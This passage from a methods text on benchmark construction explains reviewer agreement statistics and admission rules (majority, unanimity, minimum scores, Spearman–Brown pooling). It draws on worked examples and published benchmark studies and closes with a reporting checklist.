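An agreement coefficient describes the whole panel, so deciding on individual items requires a separate admission rule. The rule matters only for disputed items, because any sensible rule admits what every reviewer accepts and drops what every reviewer rejects. In OmniVCBench, where Fleiss' kappa was 0.856, the annotators split on 543 of 7,923 candidates. Requiring unanimous approval admitted 77% of the pool, and requiring just one accept vote would have admitted 84%. When kappa is low, the two rules can produce very different benchmarks.

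### Majority, unanimity and minimum scores

An admission rule can admit a faulty item or reject a good one. Suppose a pool has 800 good items and 200 faulty ones. Each reviewer accepts 95% of the good items and 20% of the faulty ones, and reviewers err independently. Fleiss' kappa for these reviewers is 0.56 whichever admission rule the builder uses.

| Rule | Good items lost | Faulty items admitted | Faulty share of the benchmark | Kappa between two panels' decisions |
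|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40 | 40 | 5.0% | 0.56 |
| Majority of three | 6 | 21 | 2.6% | 0.84 |
| All three must accept | 114 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.54 |

Unanimity admits the fewest faulty items but loses 114 good ones. The last column compares the decisions of two separate panels that apply the same rule to the same candidates. Two majority panels agree much better than two single reviewers, but two unanimous panels agree slightly worse than single reviewers, because one stray rejection can remove an item. Unanimity therefore suits a builder who has candidates to spare and for whom a wrong answer key does more harm than a lost question. The good items it loses are probably harder than average, since reviewers are more likely to hesitate over hard questions.

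These figures hold only if reviewers make mistakes independently. If all the reviewers share an error that leads them to approve ten of the 200 faulty items, all three rules admit those ten, and the unanimous panel lets through about 12 faulty items instead of two. Requiring unanimity also helps little when reviewers don't notice the same faults. It would remove 196 of BanTMedQA's 2,000 medical answers, but one doctor's rejection of an answer did not predict the other's.

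A majority rule needs an odd number of reviewers or a rule for ties. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), four military planners judged whether AI-written planning briefs met expert requirements. They split two against two on 26 of 190 verdicts, and the paper excluded those verdicts when comparing an AI judge with the majority. A benchmark builder must admit or reject each item, and if ties count as rejections, three of four reviewers must approve an item to admit it.

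With graded reviews, the usual rule is to admit items whose average grade meets a minimum. In the six-item example from the first section, a minimum of 3.5 admits items 1, 2 and 6, the same three that all reviewers voted to accept. A majority vote also admits items 3 and 5.

A minimum average grade can admit an item despite a serious objection. In the invented example from Lamichhane and Yue, kappa is −0.32 although the graders agree closely on three of the four statements. The disputed statement has grades of 3, 9 and 10. Its average of 7.33 would pass a minimum of 7 and is almost the same as the 7.67 of a statement that nobody disputes. The grader who gave the 3 had noticed that the statement dropped the words "shall maintain" from its source sentence, which changed its meaning.

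Lamichhane and Yue therefore send statements with a wide spread of grades to discussion, whatever their average. They don't use kappa to decide which statements to keep. Graders ask for a statement's removal, and the session owner approves or refuses. A benchmark builder who wants a fixed rule could combine a minimum average with a floor, such as no grade below 3, though a floor lets one harsh reviewer veto an item, as a unanimity rule does.

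Each criterion also needs its own minimum. A question that scores 5 for clarity, 5 for relevance and 1 for the correctness of its key averages 3.67, so a single minimum of 3.5 on the average would admit it despite the wrong key.

### Why a pooled verdict is steadier

A coefficient measures how well individual reviewers agree, but the admission rule usually draws on several of them. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how a longer test would perform, estimates the reliability of the average of k reviewers from the coefficient r for single reviewers:

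pooled reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

The formula treats each rating as the item's own level plus an error. If r is the share of variation that comes from the items, errors account for the remaining 1 − r. Averaging k ratings leaves the item part unchanged and divides the error part by k, so the items' share becomes r / [r + (1 − r)/k], which simplifies to the formula above.

In the ten-item example from the section on Fleiss' kappa, three reviewers had a kappa of 0.55, so the pooled reliability is 3 × 0.55 / (1 + 2 × 0.55) = 0.79. This is the predicted correlation between the panel's accept counts and those of a second panel of three.

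| Coefficient for single reviewers | Two reviewers | Three reviewers | Five reviewers | Reviewers needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 10 |
| 0.164 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 21 |

The result rests on several assumptions:

- Reviewers make their errors independently. The formula counts a mistake they all share as part of the item's level, so a panel can be reliably wrong.
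- Reviewers are interchangeable and about equally reliable. Adding a careless fourth reviewer can make the average worse.
- The future items resemble the ones used to calculate r, including the share that are faulty.
- The coefficient counts disagreements by their squared size, as Fleiss' kappa does for votes and interval alpha does for grades.
- The pooled verdict is an average, such as the share of accept votes or the mean grade.

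The last assumption matters most for admission, because an average still has to be turned into a decision. For the reviewers in the table of rules, the formula gives 0.79, but agreement between two panels' final decisions was 0.84 with majority voting and 0.54 with unanimity. A paper that reports a pooled value should therefore also report the single-reviewer coefficient, and should not apply thresholds written for kappa to the pooled value.

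Results in *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) fit the prediction that pooling labels helps. Three clinicians labelled whether AI replies to simulated people in crisis met written criteria, and the average kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.640. A panel of three AI models graded the same replies. Its kappa averaged 0.732 against the individual clinicians and was 0.821 against their majority label. The AI verdicts were the same in both comparisons, so the gain came from combining the clinicians' labels.

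### A benchmark with a kappa of 0.164

*WirelessMathBench-XL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of mathematical problems about wireless communications and reports unusually low agreement among its expert reviewers. One language model produced candidate problems by extracting the mathematics from research papers, and another removed or sent back those it scored below 3 out of 5. Five doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers then scored the rest from 1 to 5, with 3 or more meaning that the problem could be included. The team released 4,027 of the 5,205 recorded candidates (77.4%).

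Li and colleagues later calculated agreement from these records. After they set aside 1,496 blank scores and merged duplicate ones, 2,454 candidates had scores from at least two reviewers, and nearly all of those had exactly two. The agreement figures therefore cover fewer than half of the candidates.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same score out of five | 32.5% | |
| Scores within one point | 79.6% | |
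| Same decision to include or exclude | 64.1% | |
| Cohen's kappa for the decision | 0.164 | 0.124 to 0.205 |
| Cohen's kappa for the scores, all disagreements equal | 0.101 | |
| Cohen's kappa for the scores, squared differences | 0.211 | 0.169 to 0.252 |

Reviewers scored 69.2% of the problems 3 or higher, so two reviewers who decided at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time. The reviewers actually agreed 64.1% of the time, which is not much better. The interval is narrow enough to rule out an unlucky sample as the reason for the small difference.

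Li and colleagues observe that disagreement clustered at the cut-off, since 45.2% of the 882 conflicting decisions paired a 2 with a 3. The other 483 conflicts are more serious, because the two scores were at least two points apart. The published percentages imply that only about 500 pairs differed by that much, so nearly all of the reviewers who disagreed widely on a score also disagreed about whether to admit the problem. Even if every pairing of a 2 with a 3 counted as agreement, reviewers would still have disagreed about admitting one problem in five.

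They treat the scores as a record of how the screening went, not as reliable labels, and do not claim high agreement. They write that the uneven split between inclusions and exclusions lowers kappa somewhat but "does not rescue the low reliability". They add that the records cannot show why reviewers disagreed or whether revising problems reduced errors.

The same figures imply that when one reviewer included a problem, the other included it 74% of the time, and when one excluded it, the other still included it 58% of the time. Among problems with two scores, requiring both reviewers to include a problem would have admitted about 51%, and requiring only one would have admitted about 87%. The equivalent range for OmniVCBench was 77% to 84%. A second group of similar experts would probably have chosen a noticeably different set of problems.

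Most of the released problems probably have correct answers, despite the low kappa. The answers come from equations in the source papers, and the best model that Li and colleagues tested matched 91.25% of them on the 800 test problems. However, a model that had seen a paper in training could also reproduce its mistakes.

The scoring guide may explain some of the disagreement. A score of 2 covers both problems that are correct but too trivial and problems too vague to answer. Unlike vagueness, which is a defect, triviality is a matter of taste, so two reviewers could agree on every fact about an easy problem and still score it on opposite sides of the cut-off.

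Recruiting enough reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.80 would be expensive, since 21 are needed by the Spearman–Brown formula. Splitting the score of 2 into two separate questions would cost almost nothing.

### Agreement as a condition for admission

Some benchmark builders require reviewers to agree on each item as well as score it highly. Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, built 137 questions about social situations that ask a model to rank possible responses from best to worst. Two evaluators reviewed the questions first, and ten others then rated the revised versions from 1 to 5 on whether they measured the intended ability, whether their wording and answers were clear and stable, and whether they were neutral. Questions needed at least 3.5 on all three criteria and "acceptable expert agreement".

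A coefficient such as alpha compares items with one another, so agreement on a single item can only mean that its grades are close together. Qi and colleagues report the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the grades divided by their mean. It averaged between 12% and 25%, depending on the ability and the criterion.

The coefficient of variation does not correct for chance. Evaluators who tossed a coin to choose between 4 and 5 for every question would have a mean of 4.5, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a coefficient of variation of about 11%, lower than any value that Qi and colleagues report. A small spread therefore shows that evaluators used the same part of the scale, but not that they agreed on which questions were better. Alpha for the ten evaluators' first ratings would measure that agreement.

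The final scores also come from a process that favours passing. Qi and colleagues asked only the evaluators who had given a question low scores to score it again after revision, so the new average didn't reflect whether the others thought the revision had made the question worse. Suppose six of ten evaluators give a question 4 and the other four give it 2, for an average of 3.2. If two of the low scorers switch to 4 after a revision, the average becomes 3.6 and the question passes.

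Lamichhane and Yue's platform avoids this problem by deleting all of a statement's grades when its wording changes, so every grader has to score the new version.

Rein and colleagues went further and withdrew a whole set of labels because agreement was too low. The same three clinicians had rated 492 AI replies within longer conversations, once for safety on a three-point scale and once for whether the reply was fit to send. Fleiss' kappa was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send, so the team used neither set of ratings in its results. It had planned to use them to trace how a model's safety changes from turn to turn.

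The clinicians reached an agreement of 0.64 on the same conversations when they judged final replies against specific criteria. Their expertise was therefore unlikely to be the problem, and the broad questions are a more plausible cause. If the clinicians rated almost every reply as safe, the prevalence effect would also have lowered kappa, but the team would still have had no evidence that the clinicians recognised the same unsafe replies.

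Li and colleagues kept their problems despite a low kappa, while Rein and colleagues discarded their labels. These choices are consistent because Li's wireless reviewers gave scores that only helped to select problems whose answers came from elsewhere, whereas the labels from Rein's clinicians would themselves have been the measurement.

### What to do after a low value

Lopsided votes or a small sample can produce a low kappa even when reviewers are careful, so those are the first things to check. If neither explains the low kappa, the builder should look for the reviewers, items and criteria responsible.

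Agreement between each pair of reviewers, together with each reviewer's acceptance rate, shows whether one reviewer judges differently from the rest. That difference alone is not a reason to drop the reviewer. In Lamichhane and Yue's example, the grader who gave the 3 was the only one to act on a real fault, and removing that grader would have raised agreement and kept the faulty statement.

Next, the builder should sort the items by how much reviewers disagreed and check whether those with the most disagreement share a subject, writer or format. Calculating agreement separately for each criterion often narrows down the cause further.

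Rein and colleagues give a good example of such a search. Their clinicians agreed least, on 75.1% of judgements, about whether a reply had identified the user's distress. The team first suspected that subtle distress was harder to judge, but agreement was slightly lower when the user had stated the distress openly (74.0% against 79.3%). They next suspected vague criteria, but agreement was no higher on criteria that quoted the user's own words.

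The remaining explanation was a gap in the instructions. The guidelines did not say whether a reply had to name the distress or could act on it without naming it, so clinicians may have applied different standards. Rein and colleagues reached this explanation by elimination, so it is still a hypothesis. They could test it by adding the missing rule to the guidelines and having clinicians label new replies.

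The builder should rewrite the criteria and, as after a trial round, have the reviewers judge a fresh sample independently. If agreement doesn't improve, the builder should look again at the items themselves.

Some disputes will remain, and the right decision for each depends on its cause. The cause is easier to identify if each reviewer writes down their reasons before any discussion.

| What the reasons show | What to do with the item |
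|---|---|
| One reviewer missed a fact that the other can document | Settle it from the source and keep or drop the item accordingly |
| The reviewers read the question in different ways | Rewrite it and have reviewers judge the new version from scratch |
| The reviewers agree about the item but apply different standards | Add a rule to the criteria and review similar items again |
| The reviewers understand the question in the same way and each has good evidence for a different answer | Drop it, or accept more than one answer |

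The cases in the last two rows are easy to mistake for unclear questions. Having each reviewer restate the question in their own words is a simple way to tell them apart. If the restatements match and the answers still differ, better wording will not help. Such questions may be among the most interesting in the field, but a benchmark that allows only one correct answer per question cannot score them fairly.

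### Agreement after discussion

Adjudication improves the items but removes the independence that an agreement statistic needs. In the ten-item example, the reviewers split on three items and kappa was 0.55. If they discuss those three and settle on a common vote for each, kappa becomes 1, which shows only that they agreed after discussion.

The same applies when reviewers regrade items themselves after a discussion. Lamichhane and Yue's platform hides other people's scores until a grader has scored an item, so the first round is independent. Before the second round, graders argue about disputed statements in comment threads, and any agreement they reach carries over into their new grades.

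A builder should report the coefficient from the first round, as Liu and colleagues did for their office tasks, and separately report how many items the reviewers discussed in adjudication and how many decisions changed.

### High agreement can leave errors in place

Rewriting criteria can make reviewers agree without making them right. The best evidence comes from AI models that acted as reviewers. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), five models from three companies scored texts by written rules. Han and Kim split the rules into smaller clauses, found the ones on which the models disagreed most, and had one model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite only those. It saw the five models' reasons but no human ratings.

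Han and Kim compared the result with the original rules and with a control in which the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses. They fixed the hypotheses and tests before scoring began. The clearest result came from SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts had rated for qualities such as coherence and relevance.

| Change on SummEval after rewriting disputed clauses | Difference | 95% interval |
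|---|---|---|
| Alpha between the models, against the original rules | +0.069 | 0.046 to 0.092 |
| Alpha between the models, against the control | +0.074 | 0.047 to 0.097 |
| Rank correlation with expert ratings, against the original rules | −0.007 | −0.037 to 0.021 |

After the rewriting, the models agreed more with one another but no more with the experts. Han and Kim suggest that an unclear clause has several possible readings, and that the rewriting model may have used one the experts did not share. On two other datasets, the rewriting did not clearly improve either kind of agreement.

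This is one positive result from three datasets, and human experts' knowledge of their field could steer a rewrite towards the right reading. The risk still applies to them, because a panel that edits its criteria until kappa rises cannot tell from kappa whether it has settled on the correct interpretation. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

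A preliminary test from the same study shows how reviewers can agree on a plain mistake. Under one rule, a reply passed only if it asked the user no follow-up questions. Two models from different companies both passed a reply that consisted entirely of follow-up questions, even though one of them had first written that the reply failed the rule.

Expert review also misses errors. For MA-Bench, planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, and credentialed planners reviewed them. About 12% of the requirements describe a mistake that a planning brief should avoid, and for these a "pass" means that the mistake is present. When four planners used a sample of the requirements to grade real briefs, they agreed less on this group, and their notes suggested that the reversed meaning of "pass" was the cause. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that 13 items in the group, roughly one in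 twelve, were worded so that a "pass" meant the mistake was absent, and corrected them before grading any model for the benchmark.

Low agreement helped reveal those 13 items because the planners tried to use them. If everyone had misread the reversed wording in the same way, agreement would have stayed high and nobody would have had a reason to check the items.

A builder can look for shared mistakes by having outside experts audit a random sample of the admitted items. The experts either solve the items without seeing the key or check the key against the source. For *DMAIC-Bench*, experts reviewed 60 decision points without knowing the benchmark's labels, and agreed with 55 of them. The team kept all five disputed labels, so a reader would want to see its reason for each.

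If the auditors find no faults in 100 randomly chosen items, the true share of faulty items could still be as high as about 3%. With 30 items, it could be nearly 10%.

### What to report

Han and Kim follow a published checklist that asks for the rating scale, the treatment of ties and abstentions, and the level at which ratings were combined. A benchmark paper needs these and several other details, most of which fit in one paragraph and a small table:

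- the number of candidates, how the builder chose the reviewed sample, and any filtering or planted faults before the review
- the number of reviewers, their expertise, their connection to the project, the number of ratings per item and how the builder assigned them
- the written criteria, the scale and any cut-off that turns grades into votes, with a note that the builder fixed them before the review
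- the number of items with each possible count of accept votes, or the number of ratings at each grade
- observed agreement and the full name of the coefficient, with the difference function for alpha or the software and option used
- the 95% interval, and whether it allows for a different set of reviewers as well as different items
- a second coefficient when one category dominates, chosen in advance
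- separate results for each criterion, as Rein and colleagues give when they list raw agreement, how often replies met the criterion, kappa and AC1 side by side
- the number of missing and "cannot judge" answers, and how the calculation treated them
- agreement before any discussion, and separately the number of items adjudicated and decisions changed
- the pooled reliability, if the paper gives one, with the number of reviewers it assumes
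- the admission rule, including how it handles ties, and the number of items admitted, revised and dropped
- whether reviewers judged the revised items again, and which reviewers did so
- the evidence that admitted items are correct, such as independent solutions or an audit, with the number of items checked and the number found faulty
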